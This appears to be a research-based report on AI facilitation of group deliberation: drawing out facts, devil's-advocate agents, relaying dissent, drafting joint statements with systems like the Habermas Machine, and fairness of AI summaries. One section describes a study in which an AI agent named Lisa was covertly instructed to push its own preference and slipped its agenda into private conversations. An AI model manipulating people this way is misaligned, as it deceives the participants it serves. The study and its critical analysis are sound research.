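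Córdova and colleagues suggest that the AI's summaries may have made members take a colleague's facts more seriously. The AI may instead have made people readier to agree. Both kinds of AI greatly increased the odds of a unanimous vote, and the experiment counted a group as wrong if two members chose A and the third held out. Readiness to agree helps when someone in the group already has good grounds for the right answer, but it could do harm when everyone is moving towards the wrong one.

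### Why the results differ

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. With AI, the share of groups choosing the best option went from 31% to 23% in the city task and from 33% to 57% in the hiring task. If the AI's true effect were the same in both, a gap this wide would arise about one time in a hundred. But the experiments differed in many ways at once:

| | City task | Hiring task |
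|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Members' initial information | All favoured the same wrong city | Each favoured a different candidate, one of them the right one |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds, or on request | When a score passed 70 |
| Dissent | None planned | A devil's advocate message after quick agreement |
| What the AI knew about members | Their names | In the shared version, also which topics each had private facts about |
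| Rule for choosing | Members weighed the facts themselves | Most exceptional ratings wins |
| Measure of success | A majority chose the best option | All three chose the best option |

No study has separated these causes, but the most plausible is the members' initial information. Each hiring group had someone whose own facts favoured A and who could argue for A from the start, while nobody in a city group had that reason to argue for Eldoron. The successful groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment also began with supporters of the best candidate. This would also explain why the city groups ignored facts they had already shared.

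The devil's advocate messages may have mattered too. About three quarters of participants with the shared AI saw at least one, compared with just over half of those with a private AI. Such messages might have been even more useful in the city task, where nobody had a reason to object, but Alsobay and colleagues' facilitator only collected and organized facts. Other experiments have studied AI devil's advocates in isolation.

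The shared AI in the hiring task had an easily overlooked advantage because its instructions showed which members had information on which topics. They listed mentorship and teaching beside one member's name and funding beside another's. The AI was not given any candidate's ratings, but it could ask the right member about each topic, whereas the AI in the city task could only ask a quiet member to say more.

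The hiring task was also more like arithmetic because it had a clear rule and a bonus. Once members had shared the facts, they could count them, whereas the city groups had to decide how much humidity matters. Smaller groups, a better model and better timing could each have helped too. But a stronger model would not have solved the city groups' main problem, because they already had the facts. Both models are now well behind the best available.

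An experiment could separate the two most likely causes by giving every group the same task. In half the groups, all members would start out favouring the same wrong option, and in the other half, members would disagree. The AI would play devil's advocate in only some groups of each kind.

Until someone tests this, the clinic committee should expect its meeting to resemble the city task, because all three members start out preferring site B. An AI that draws out facts may not be enough. Alsobay and colleagues suggest alternating between collecting information and reflecting on it, or having members rank the options step by step. After sharing their notes, members could each score both sites again using the full list of facts before anyone argues for one.

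### How AI compares with a human facilitator

The city experiment also compared the AI with human facilitators, and the AI was better at getting people to contribute. Groups with an AI facilitator shared about 2.5 more facts than groups with a human one. The AI called on someone by name at least once in every group, while almost a quarter of the human facilitators never did. On five-point scales, groups rated the AI 0.4 points higher than the human facilitators for encouraging people to share information and 0.6 points higher for helping them summarize it.

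The AI facilitator also wrote far more than the human ones. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans. Over ten minutes, it wrote about 550 words, while the typical human facilitator wrote about 80. Groups rated the AI as more distracting than the humans, though they found neither very distracting. Some participants complained of repetition or of feeling rushed. Neither kind of facilitator clearly improved the decision.

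The human facilitators were ordinary participants recruited online, given short instructions and no training. The results show that an AI can outdo a willing amateur at drawing out facts in a text chat. They provide little evidence about how AI compares with a professional, who may know how to handle an offended member or a domineering chair. Córdova and colleagues used no human facilitators, because most groups meet without one. Alsobay and colleagues searched an online directory and found that most of the US facilitators listed charged $1,500–3,000 a day, so for many groups the realistic alternative to AI is no facilitator.

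Some evidence suggests that software can replace a human moderator for certain purposes. Gelauff and colleagues describe a randomized trial in Finland that compared discussions on the Stanford platform with human-moderated discussions held in person and by video. Participants' opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. But the discussions may still have differed in quality, and because the platform relies mostly on fixed rules, the trial did not test an LLM that writes its own messages.

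### Private and public messages

Software can privately prompt a quiet member to speak, whereas a human facilitator usually has to ask in front of everyone. *Exploring Socially Acceptable 3D Feedback Design for Inclusive Small-Group Conversation* (2026) describes earlier research which found that public feedback has more social influence but can embarrass people, while private feedback avoids the embarrassment but may be easier to ignore. One participant in the city experiment said the AI's public prompts made them feel pressured and singled out, while another said the AI had reminded them to start sharing.

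Do, Kong and colleagues (2022), in *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, tested how a chatbot could involve the least active member of a group. They asked 42 groups of three to six strangers to write a slogan for a bake sale. In each group, the chatbot's message either named the least active member or addressed everyone, and appeared either publicly or privately. A private message naming the person was the most effective way to balance participation, and the one participants liked best. The researchers had expected naming someone to work less well in private, where nobody else could see whether the person responded. However, the study compared six versions of the chatbot, so only about seven groups used each one.

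A much larger study used the Stanford platform, which privately prompts people who have been silent for three minutes but skips some of these prompts at random. In *Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, Gelauff, Dindukurthi and colleagues (2024) found that people asked to speak within 30 seconds after about 10.4% of the 27,899 prompts sent, compared with 6.4% of the 5,222 skipped. GPT-4 rated what people said after a prompt about as highly as what others said without one. The first prompt worked best, and by the fourth the effect had disappeared.

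The hiring experiment seems to favour public messages. Groups made as many correct decisions with a private AI as with a shared one, but participants rated the shared AI higher on all eight questions about their experience, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in the feeling of collaborating with the AI. Some people with a private AI disliked that it told each member something different.

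These findings are compatible if some messages work better in private and others work better when the whole group sees them. Do and colleagues' chatbot only encouraged people to participate, whereas the private AIs in the hiring task also summarized the discussion and argued against the emerging choice. People may prefer to be nudged in private. But members who read different summaries may later disagree about what the group said, and they cannot correct counterarguments that only another member sees. This explanation is inferred from separate studies, and no experiment has tested it directly.

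A chatbot can also privately ask a talkative member to bring in a quiet one. Participants in Do and colleagues' study found this less intrusive and less embarrassing than a direct public prompt from the chatbot. It also means the invitation comes from a person, though it gives the talkative member an extra task.

*Unexpected Outcomes: Digital Nudges in Online Teamwork* (Tepper School of Business, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly 170 online groups. Prompting members to discuss their skills improved how well they worked together, but showing them in real time how much each person was contributing reduced the group's total effort.

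### Choosing the settings

The person who convenes a meeting has to decide when the AI may speak, how much it may write, who sees its messages and what information it may access.

Current models often mistime their messages in group discussions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, had 89 people hold group chats, write factual messages that would have helped, and mark when each message should have appeared. The researchers then replayed the chats one turn at a time to 15 AI models, which had to decide when to post. On average, the models picked a moment that at least one participant considered ideal 19.0% of the time, and 46.4% of their placements came before anyone would have welcomed the message. People who had not been in the chats did slightly better, picking an ideal moment 23.7% of the time and posting too early 39.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 3.6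 Flash, picked an ideal moment more often than they did, at 32.8%.

When the models could read the whole chat first, they matched someone's ideal moment 57.8% of the time. The hard part was predicting whether a better moment would come. In their reasoning, they almost always justified posting by saying that the message was relevant, and almost never considered waiting. Nudges and summaries may be easier to time than facts, but a convener can still tell the AI to consider waiting, or replace its judgement with a simple rule, such as posting after three minutes of silence. Given the Stanford results, two or three nudges per person are probably enough.

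The AI will sometimes nudge someone who was about to speak, and sometimes overlook someone who needed an invitation. Raising the threshold for intervening reduces unnecessary nudges but causes the AI to overlook more people. It makes sense to set the threshold high in a meeting where members already speak freely. *To Err is AI* (2023) found that a follow-up message repairing a mistaken intervention improved the discussion experience of the people who received it.

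The length of an AI's contributions matters more when people are speaking than when they are typing. *Jarvis* (2026) points out that a spoken contribution from an AI uses shared airtime and displaces whoever might have spoken next. If the AI in the city experiment had spoken at 150 words a minute, it would have talked for almost four minutes of a ten-minute meeting. A convener can have the AI show its summaries on a screen instead of speaking them, and limit its nudges to one sentence. Asking the AI to be brief is not enough, since Alsobay and colleagues had told theirs to be as concise as possible.

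A reasonable starting point is for the AI to send nudges privately and post summaries and counterarguments where everyone can read them. Ordinary office software is starting to support this. Microsoft's developer documentation describes a preview feature that lets an AI agent write privately to one person inside a group or meeting chat. If an AI can do this, the convener should tell all members beforehand and keep a record of the messages, because a private message can influence a vote without anyone else noticing.

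The last choice is what information to give the AI. In both experiments it had no access to the facts about the options, so it could not recommend one based on information the members lacked. Withholding the facts also suits a group that does not want to give an AI confidential material. But without them, the AI cannot tell when an important fact is missing. Giving it the members' full notes would solve that problem, but would also let it choose which facts to bring up, which is closer to an adviser's work. The clinic committee could instead give it a list of the topics each member wrote about, such as rent, repairs or the lease, without the details or anyone's preference. The AI could then ask the right member to explain the lease.

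Members' ratings are a poor guide to whether these settings work. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), a study of groups allocating money to charity, cites findings that satisfaction can be a poor measure of the quality of reasoning, and the city groups were satisfied with discussions that mostly led to the wrong city. Better checks are whether each member contributed something new and whether the final reasons include facts that only one person knew. Córdova and colleagues also warn that groups may come to depend on an AI facilitator, so a monthly committee could leave it off at some meetings and see whether the quiet members still speak.

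## Supporting dissent and members with less power

An AI facilitator can get a quiet member to speak, but the others may still ignore what that person says. Suppose the clinic committee consisted of a senior doctor, two county officials and one patient. The facilitator gives everyone equal time, and the patient explains that the ramp at site B ices over in January. An official promises to look into it, and the committee goes back to discussing the rent.

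### Why equal turns are not enough

Disagreeing is riskier for some members than for others. A patient may depend on the doctor for treatment, much as a junior employee depends on a manager for promotion. People in this position often agree aloud while still disagreeing in private. Being outnumbered adds to the pressure. Listeners also judge a remark partly by who makes it. They may take an official's estimate of repair costs as evidence but a patient's account of an icy ramp as a complaint, even if the patient is the more reliable witness.

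Supporting members with less power matters most when organizers have recruited people affected by the decision, such as a patient on a committee. If the other members ignore the patient, the committee loses the knowledge it invited the patient to provide but can still claim to have consulted patients.

Group members with less power can speak as much as others and still feel they have less influence. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* reports an experiment on groups with one junior and three senior members. In discussions without AI, juniors sent an average of 15.0 messages and seniors 14.9, but juniors rated their influence on the outcome at 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for seniors.

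### An AI that argues and an AI that relays

The researchers randomly assigned 96 Korean participants to these roles in 24 groups. Every group held two 20-minute text discussions, one about whom to promote and one about which contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe, proven option, and the juniors' favoured a bold one. Juniors also believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation, although everyone received the same amount.

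Each group had two discussions, one of them without AI. In the other, half the groups had an AI that argued against the majority. After every eight messages, GPT-4o identified the view that at least two members shared, then posted a question to make them reconsider it. Its instructions were to agree with something first and then raise its point gently.

In the other 12 groups, the AI could also pass on the junior's dissent. The junior wrote to it privately, and at its next turn the AI reworded the message and posted it as its own opinion. When it had no private message to pass on, it posted a counterargument of its own. Seniors therefore could not tell whether an objection came from the junior or the AI, and only juniors knew about the private channel. The researchers expected this to protect juniors better than an anonymous suggestion box, which reveals that somebody in the group disagrees.

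Instead, juniors felt worse with the relay than with no AI at all. These are their average ratings on seven-point scales:

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI that argues | AI that argues and relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable expressing opinions | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Influenced the outcome | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
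| Satisfied with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

Seniors were comfortable and satisfied in all three conditions.

With this many comparisons, some differences will look significant by chance. A Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Juniors typed about 23% more with the relay than without AI, but the difference was not significant after the correction, and they sent about the same number of messages. The evidence that relaying dissent increases participation is therefore weak.

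The published estimates allow a similar check on the juniors' ratings. The researchers compared each kind of AI with no AI on 14 ratings, which makes 28 comparisons and lowers the threshold to about 0.18%. Four harms from the relay meet this threshold: juniors felt less comfortable speaking, more marginalized, less influential and less satisfied with the process. The AI that only argued made juniors more satisfied with the outcome and with their own performance. Both gains meet the threshold, but the apparent reduction in marginalization from this AI does not. Even the results that meet the threshold come from only 12 juniors with each kind of AI, and comfort and marginalization were each measured with a single survey question.

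Interviews suggest that the relay failed partly because its messages were labelled as coming from an AI. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did juniors no harm when the AI was only making its own arguments, but with the relay they watched the group dismiss their views and could not claim them as their own. They also had to manage a private conversation alongside the public one, then wait up to eight messages for their point to appear.

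Neither AI gave juniors much more say. Across all the discussions, about 80% of decisions matched the seniors' preference, partly because three of the four members started out on that side. With 12 decisions for each kind of AI, the experiment could easily have missed a modest shift. But Lee and Lee (2026), two of the experiment's researchers, conclude in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that neither method was enough to change what groups decided. In an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior felt less alone when an AI also disagreed, while another thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, the group might as well save its energy and decide without AI.

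### What a devil's advocate should argue against

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) had already tested an LLM as devil's advocate, with 350 people in 120 groups. As in the team's earlier COMPAS experiment, groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Members first made their own predictions, then saw one from an AI model, discussed the case and voted. The researchers had deliberately trained this model without data on Black defendants with few prior crimes. It was right about only 48% of such defendants, against 66% overall.

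GPT-3.5 played devil's advocate in four ways. It challenged either the members' initial majority view or the prediction of the model advising the group, and it either posted three short critiques at the start or replied throughout the discussion. Only the version that challenged the advising model throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or at most about seven percentage points, and would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing four versions. Arguing against the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. No version clearly made groups less likely to follow the advising model when it was wrong.

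People in the most accurate groups also rated their own performance lowest. They rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made members somewhat uncomfortable. A group that drops its devil's advocate because members dislike it may therefore lose something useful.

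Chiang and colleagues suggest that challenging the majority may have had so little effect because GPT-3.5 argued unconvincingly, or because its challenges lowered members' confidence and made them less willing to talk. They also cite older research which found that dissent was most powerful when the dissenter believed it. Current models argue far better than GPT-3.5, but their dissent still doesn't come from a colleague who will be unhappy with the decision.

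Córdova and colleagues later included a devil's advocate in their facilitation system and instructed it to challenge the group's current consensus before members made a final decision. The experiment with juniors and seniors also used a devil's advocate, but in groups whose members differed in power. There, the AI made dissenters more satisfied without changing the decision.

A devil's advocate should challenge whatever is leading the group to agree. If an AI adviser has scored site B highest and the committee is inclined to accept the score, the devil's advocate should challenge the score. If the officials favour site B for reasons of their own, it should challenge those reasons.

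### Sharing one AI or consulting it privately

Where members talk to an AI also affects who can question it. Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* with 18 pairs of friends, colleagues or partners. Each pair held three discussions of 12–15 minutes by video call, on questions such as how to divide the space in a school on Mars. The researchers told one person to hold a strong preference and the other a flexible one. The participants did not know that Lisa, a talking AI built on GPT-4o, had its own preference and instructions to nudge them towards it.

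The pairs used a different interface for each discussion. In one, Lisa sat at the table and could speak whenever the conversation paused. In another, it waited at the edge of the screen and could raise a virtual hand, but could speak only after someone invited it to the table. In the third, it was absent from the call, and each person could visit it in a private room.

When Lisa, the AI, was in the shared space, people challenged it together, and one person's doubts often prompted the other's. But they also treated it like a co-worker, inviting it to speak when conversation slowed and asking it for a "sanity check" even after they had agreed. This gave it more chances to push its preference. Some participants were more polite to it than they would have been alone because their partner was watching. Most pairs who invited Lisa in from the edge kept it in the shared space for the rest of the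 discussion. Removing it could mean negotiating with a partner who wanted it to stay.

When people consulted Lisa privately, they brought back only what seemed relevant. This kept many of Lisa's suggestions out of the shared discussion, but people often chose whatever helped their own side. In one pair, each person privately asked Lisa to help win the other over. Lisa's nudges were also harder to notice. When one participant suggested that pupils could bond by cooking together, Lisa praised the idea and then added a lesson about how spices travel around the world, which served its agenda. The participant's partner had not heard the exchange, so could not point this out. People with strong preferences said they watched for errors less in this arrangement than when Lisa waited at the edge of the call.

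Participants' ratings of Lisa's influence on the final decision did not differ significantly between the interfaces. The study therefore shows different ways an AI can influence people, but not which has the larger effect. Participants also worked in pairs, which have no majority, and Johnson and colleagues recruited people who knew each other partly to limit differences in power.

In the shared space, Lisa tended to support the person with the stronger preference, because that person's arguments dominated the conversation it was responding to. That person often noticed and made room for the other. A friend may do this willingly, but in an unequal group, a county official who wants site B might welcome the extra support.

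A group can also share an AI by writing its questions together. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026), in *From Efficiency to Deliberation*, tried this with about 70 people at workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin. Participants agreed on each prompt, a facilitator typed it in, and everyone saw the answer on a screen. The researchers gave the answers a flat, official tone to provoke criticism, and participants questioned what the answers left out. Agreeing on a prompt also made people discuss the assumptions behind their wording.

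The evidence comes from field notes and facilitators' accounts, with no comparison group. The method can also fail dissenters, because a majority that controls the wording can leave out the question dissenters most want to ask. The clinic committee could let each member ask the AI one question in their own words and show everyone the answer.

### When a machine voices the objection

People often follow an AI adviser too readily, yet the seniors found an AI objector easy to dismiss. One likely reason is that its job was to disagree. If an AI would object to any site, the fact that it objects to site B is not evidence against that site, and only its reasons can be. Some seniors noticed that the AI's position shifted with the group's. If the seniors had come to favor the junior's option, the AI's instructions would have required it to argue against that too.

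The reasons may still be good, so the group needs a rule that requires members to answer them. The researchers who ran the experiment suggest having every member reply briefly to the AI's question, or update their rating of the options, before the group decides. The clinic committee could wait to vote until someone writes down how patients will get up the ramp in January. Nobody in the experiment was required to reply or update their rating, so the effect of such a rule on decisions is unknown.

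An AI that speaks for a person can also misstate their views. The relay's instructions were to use varied vocabulary, present its view gently and avoid repeating criticisms. A firm objection could therefore arrive as a mild suggestion, and a dissenter could not use the relay to insist on a point the group had dismissed. One participant complained, "It conveyed my idea too formally." The AI should show the dissenter its wording first, let them edit or reject it, and post it when they choose. Reviewing the wording takes attention away from a live discussion, so this works better when members exchange written comments over several days.

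Rewording also does little to hide who is speaking in a small group. If only one member of the committee is a patient, everyone will guess who told the AI about the ramp. Keeping the channel secret from the others, as the experiment did, makes guessing harder but deceives them about who is taking part. Real groups should know that the channel exists, which makes consent more important. Before the meeting, the organizer should tell the patient who can read the private messages and that colleagues may recognize their source. The patient should be free to refuse the channel and still take part. A second patient on the committee would make the source harder to identify and give the first a human ally, but the experiment did not compare its AIs with a second junior.

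The experiment's most positive result was that juniors were more satisfied when an AI argued against the majority, but the seniors still usually got their way. Perhaps the juniors rightly felt that the group had considered more views. The hardest objection is that an organization could use such an AI to make people content with decisions they cannot influence, which is close to what Arnstein called therapy. Ohren and colleagues warn of a similar "illusion of influence", and Lee and Lee point out that senior people may adopt these tools in ways that serve the majority. A group may also feel it has dealt with dissent because the AI has voiced some. To guard against this, the chair can privately ask each member before the vote whether any concern remains unanswered, and record what the group changed in response. The AI's own objections should never count as consultation with patients.

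A relay may still be worth using when someone could lose their job or their care by disagreeing openly and would otherwise stay silent. Elsewhere, an AI that raises its own questions is safer, because nobody's standing depends on how the group treats them. In either case, the patient should be able to take over the argument at any time by saying "that was my point" or by starting to explain the ramp. The AI should then stop arguing that point, and the chair should make sure the others answer the patient.

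## Letting AI summarise views and draft joint statements

Even if the other committee members answer the patient's point about the ramp, whoever writes up the discussion can still leave it out. Most people outside the committee will read only the written version. An AI can write it as a summary, which describes what people said, or as a joint statement, which commits them to a position.

### A true summary that loses the decisive objection

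Suppose the committee invites comments on site B, and 50 patients reply. Forty support it, mostly because of the buses, and nine prefer site A or worry about parking. The remaining patient uses a wheelchair, needs treatment three times a week, and writes that the ramp ices over in January and that there is no other way in. An AI then gives the committee this summary: "Most patients support site B because of its bus links. Some raised concerns about access and parking."

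Both sentences are true, and a committee that reads only them will probably sign the lease. In the summary, the wheelchair user's comment counts as one vote in 50, but it is also a factual claim. If it's correct, the other 49 patients have a reason to reconsider too. Whoever checks a summary should therefore ask whether any single comment, if true, would change the decision.

The word "access" hid the objection. Weinberg imagines the same problem in a state consultation on healthcare, where the AI files many Spanish-language responses about care for undocumented residents under "access and affordability". It also reports a split between supporters of rural clinics and supporters of urban hospitals as broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure".

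### How the Habermas Machine drafts a joint statement

Researchers led by a team at Google DeepMind built a system that asks people to approve the text it writes about them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Participants never talk to each other. The system works like a mediator who sees each side privately and then proposes a text that all of them might accept:

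1. Each member of a group of about five privately writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model uses each person's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, which selects the statements that people will see.
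5. The participants rank those statements themselves, and their votes pick a winner.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The system uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to write revised statements, and the participants rank these too.
8. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The simulated election is the least familiar step, but a small example shows how it works. Suppose a county official, a nurse and a patient have written about the clinic, and the first model has produced three statements:

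- *Buses:* "Choose site B for its bus links and low rent."
- *Ramp:* "Choose site B if the owner first makes the entrance safe in winter."
- *Repairs:* "Choose site A because it needs no repairs."

The second model predicts these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Buses | Ramp | Repairs |
| Nurse | Ramp | Buses | Repairs |
| Patient | Repairs | Ramp | Buses |

Counting only first choices gives a three-way tie, but comparing the statements in pairs breaks it. The nurse and the patient prefer Ramp to Buses, and the official and the nurse prefer Ramp to Repairs, so Ramp beats each 2–1 and wins. The Habermas Machine's counting rule always picks a statement that beats every other in this way. The rule also prevents two nearly identical statements from splitting their supporters' votes.

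Now suppose the nurse's paragraph was mostly about buses, and the model wrongly predicts that the nurse would put Buses first and Ramp second. Buses then beats both other statements 2–1, and the group may never see the condition about the ramp, because people can vote only on statements selected using the predictions. The critiques matter because they give the patient another chance to ask for the ramp.

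### What the 2024 study found

Tessler and colleagues tested the system on 5,734 people in the UK. To compare it with human mediators, they formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each group as the mediator. The mediators got training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. On each question, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the AI, and they preferred the AI's 56% of the time. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but people endorsed them more strongly even when the researchers accounted for length. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

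These mediators were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after hearing critiques. In other groups, where the AI could revise, people chose its revised statement over the first one 64–68% of the time. People might like a text better just because they worked on it, so the researchers had 50 more groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system. Only one version was given the critiques, and the groups ranked its statements higher.

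Opinions also converged. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue, and this gap grew by about eight points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five widens the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was as if one person had done so in every five groups. In another 75 groups, members read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change.

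That last comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary deliberation than it appears, because people in the unmediated groups could not talk to each other either. No part of the study compared the Habermas Machine with a conversation. An exploratory analysis also found similar convergence on questions where the human mediator's statement had beaten the AI's, so private mediation may matter more than whether a human or an AI does it.

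The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The participants heard no expert testimony, which a normal assembly would include.

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old. Current models write much better, so they would probably beat amateur mediators by a wider margin. Most later criticism is about problems that better writing would not fix.

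### Sorting opinions instead of merging them

Some systems collect opinions without asking everyone to support one text. Polis, an open-source platform, lets people submit statements of up to about 140 characters and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements, but not reply to them. Software then groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which all the groups support.

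Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, describe a well-known success for this approach. In 2015, Taiwan was debating whether to admit the ride-sharing company Uber. On vTaiwan, a public forum that has used Polis, both sides came to support statements such as "private passenger vehicles should be registered". The government drew on this agreement in its new regulations.

Dudy and colleagues used Polis to ask members of an academic conference on fairness in AI what the conference should become. Six people at a workshop wrote the first 33 statements, and over five weeks 128 people cast 4,531 votes. The researchers used LLMs mainly at the end. One model suggested themes, and two of the researchers checked them. Three models and the same two researchers then sorted the statements into the themes by majority vote, and an automated system summarized the voting on each theme for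 one researcher to review. Anyone can check the summaries against the original statements and votes.

Polis could also miss the icy ramp, but for a different reason. Most voters have never used the ramp, so they would pass on the statement, making it look unimportant. At the conference, a third of all votes were passes. People can also miss statements that are added late. Of the 61 statements, 12 arrived after at least 53 people had started voting, and those people had to come back to see them. Dudy and colleagues also found Polis weak at helping people develop a proposal together.

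Engaged California, a state programme, collects longer comments. Its first two rounds covered recovery from the 2025 Los Angeles fires and ways to make state government more efficient. Government Technology reports that staff can ask an LLM questions about the comments, such as what themes are emerging, and that after the comment period AI helps to categorise and combine them for a final report. According to Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose California office helped to develop these methods, officials could trace recommendations in the second round to specific comments by individual people. The 2026 round, on AI and work, began by taking comments from anyone in the state. MeriTalk reported that a smaller group reflecting the state's workforce would then discuss policy recommendations in live forums.

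| System | What the software does | What people still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine | Writes statements and predicts who will prefer which | Participants rank statements, criticize the winner and choose the final version |
| Polis | Groups people by their votes, sometimes with an LLM to name themes | Participants write and vote on the statements, and organizers interpret the pattern |
| Engaged California | Finds themes in comments and helps write the report | Staff decide what to ask and report, and a smaller group discusses recommendations |

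### Agreement without a meeting

In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. Sætra argues that disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand the values behind each other's positions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another, so they may have found wording everyone could accept while the underlying conflict remained.

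Another objection is that agreement is the wrong target. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarizes Alessandro Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Maximizing endorsement also favors vague statements. "The clinic should be easy for everyone to reach" might win unanimous support from the committee, but it doesn't choose a site. Tessler and colleagues' raters found the AI's statements informative, so vagueness was not a serious problem in their small groups, but the pressure toward it grows with the number of people a statement has to satisfy.

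Defenders of AI mediation reply that real meetings have drawbacks too. Tessler and colleagues point out that their system wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. They add that every participant's ranking counts equally in the simulated election. In a meeting, a confident speaker can have more influence than a quiet one, and people may hide unpopular views. Tessler and colleagues tested groups of no more than five, but they expect the method to extend to hundreds of people because newer models can process a thousand opinions at once. They also suggest that people may endorse a statement because it reports their disagreement fairly, even if they don't share every view in it. They accept that private mediation loses body language and the chance to build relationships, and they want it to be one part of a larger process.

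The argument from scale is the strongest of these replies. When Fort Collins, Colorado, received more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed land-use plan, the respondents could not all talk to each other, and Weinberg says AI made it possible to analyse what they wrote. The argument from equal weight is weaker. The election gives each predicted ranking one vote, but if the model misreads the nurse's paragraph, the nurse's vote supports an opinion the nurse does not hold. People who write briefly or unclearly probably face this risk more often. Speed is an advantage only if the time saved was not useful to the deliberation. Chwalisz and colleagues ask whether a tool strengthens people's abilities or substitutes for them, and they warn that automation can remove the "productive friction" that makes assemblies valuable.

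Human participation also limits scale. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, however fast the AI works. It proposes letting AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent people, which would remove the limit by taking over most of what people still do in the Habermas Machine. The clinic committee doesn't need either system to replace its discussion, because its members can talk first and then have an AI draft what they agreed.

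### Whose points go missing

Tessler and colleagues checked whether their system ignored minorities. On questions that divided a group, the minority averaged 29% of members. Minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. This is good evidence that the system did not just side with the majority. But the researchers measured only where each statement fell between agreement and disagreement, so a statement about the clinic could lean further towards site A and still leave out the ramp.

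*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), a larger study, looked at whether summaries include what individuals wrote. LLMs summarized the opinions of 3,000 people in the US on ten questions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated how well a summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model to judge summaries, then used it to score 18 LLMs on a scale from 0 to 1.

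The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, the summaries represented people who said yes less well than everyone else, by up to 0.08. On how AI is changing life, the gap was about 0.02. When the researchers split people at random, the gap was 0.001–0.002. They also used software to find unusual opinions, such as the claim that tariffs help restart conversations about race. The summaries represented these less well too, by 0.03–0.04 on average.

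Fewer than 10% of the people in these two minorities belonged to both. Many people with an unusual reason evidently did not know it was unusual. An organizer who asks "Does anyone feel left out?" will therefore miss some of the people whose points are most likely to be dropped.

These gaps are modest, and they depend on a judge whose scores correlated only moderately with human ratings (about 0.48). Ordinary LLMs were much worse judges, with a correlation of 0.20 at best, so asking a second chatbot whether a summary is fair is a weak check. The researchers did not score any summaries written by people, so the study cannot show whether a human note-taker would do better. Weinberg proposes requiring that comparison and allowing public use of a tool only if it preserves dissenting and uncommon points about as well as people do.

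The study also weakens the argument from scale. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that. A model that can read a thousand opinions may not represent them any better than it represents a hundred. Newer LLMs may do better than the 18 in the study, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But the best and worst of those 18 were only 0.07 apart, so switching models made little difference.

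### When the summary changes what people think

After each question, Tessler and colleagues asked participants what best expressed their current view. Two thirds of the time, people chose the AI's final group statement over the opinion they had written themselves. Yet 60% of the time, they reported that their view had not changed. So in at least a quarter of cases, people preferred the AI's text to their own while saying they had not changed their minds. The AI may have put their view better than they could, or they may have adopted a slightly different view without noticing. That is a risk whenever an AI presents people with a text as a statement of their own views.

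Summaries can influence the people who read them. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated online discussions with two kinds of AI summary. Summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed or disagreed moved readers towards the majority view more than the comments alone did. Written summaries made polarized discussions seem more balanced than they were, and readers changed their opinions less. Since each format had its own effect, a committee can't avoid influence by choosing the one that looks more neutral.

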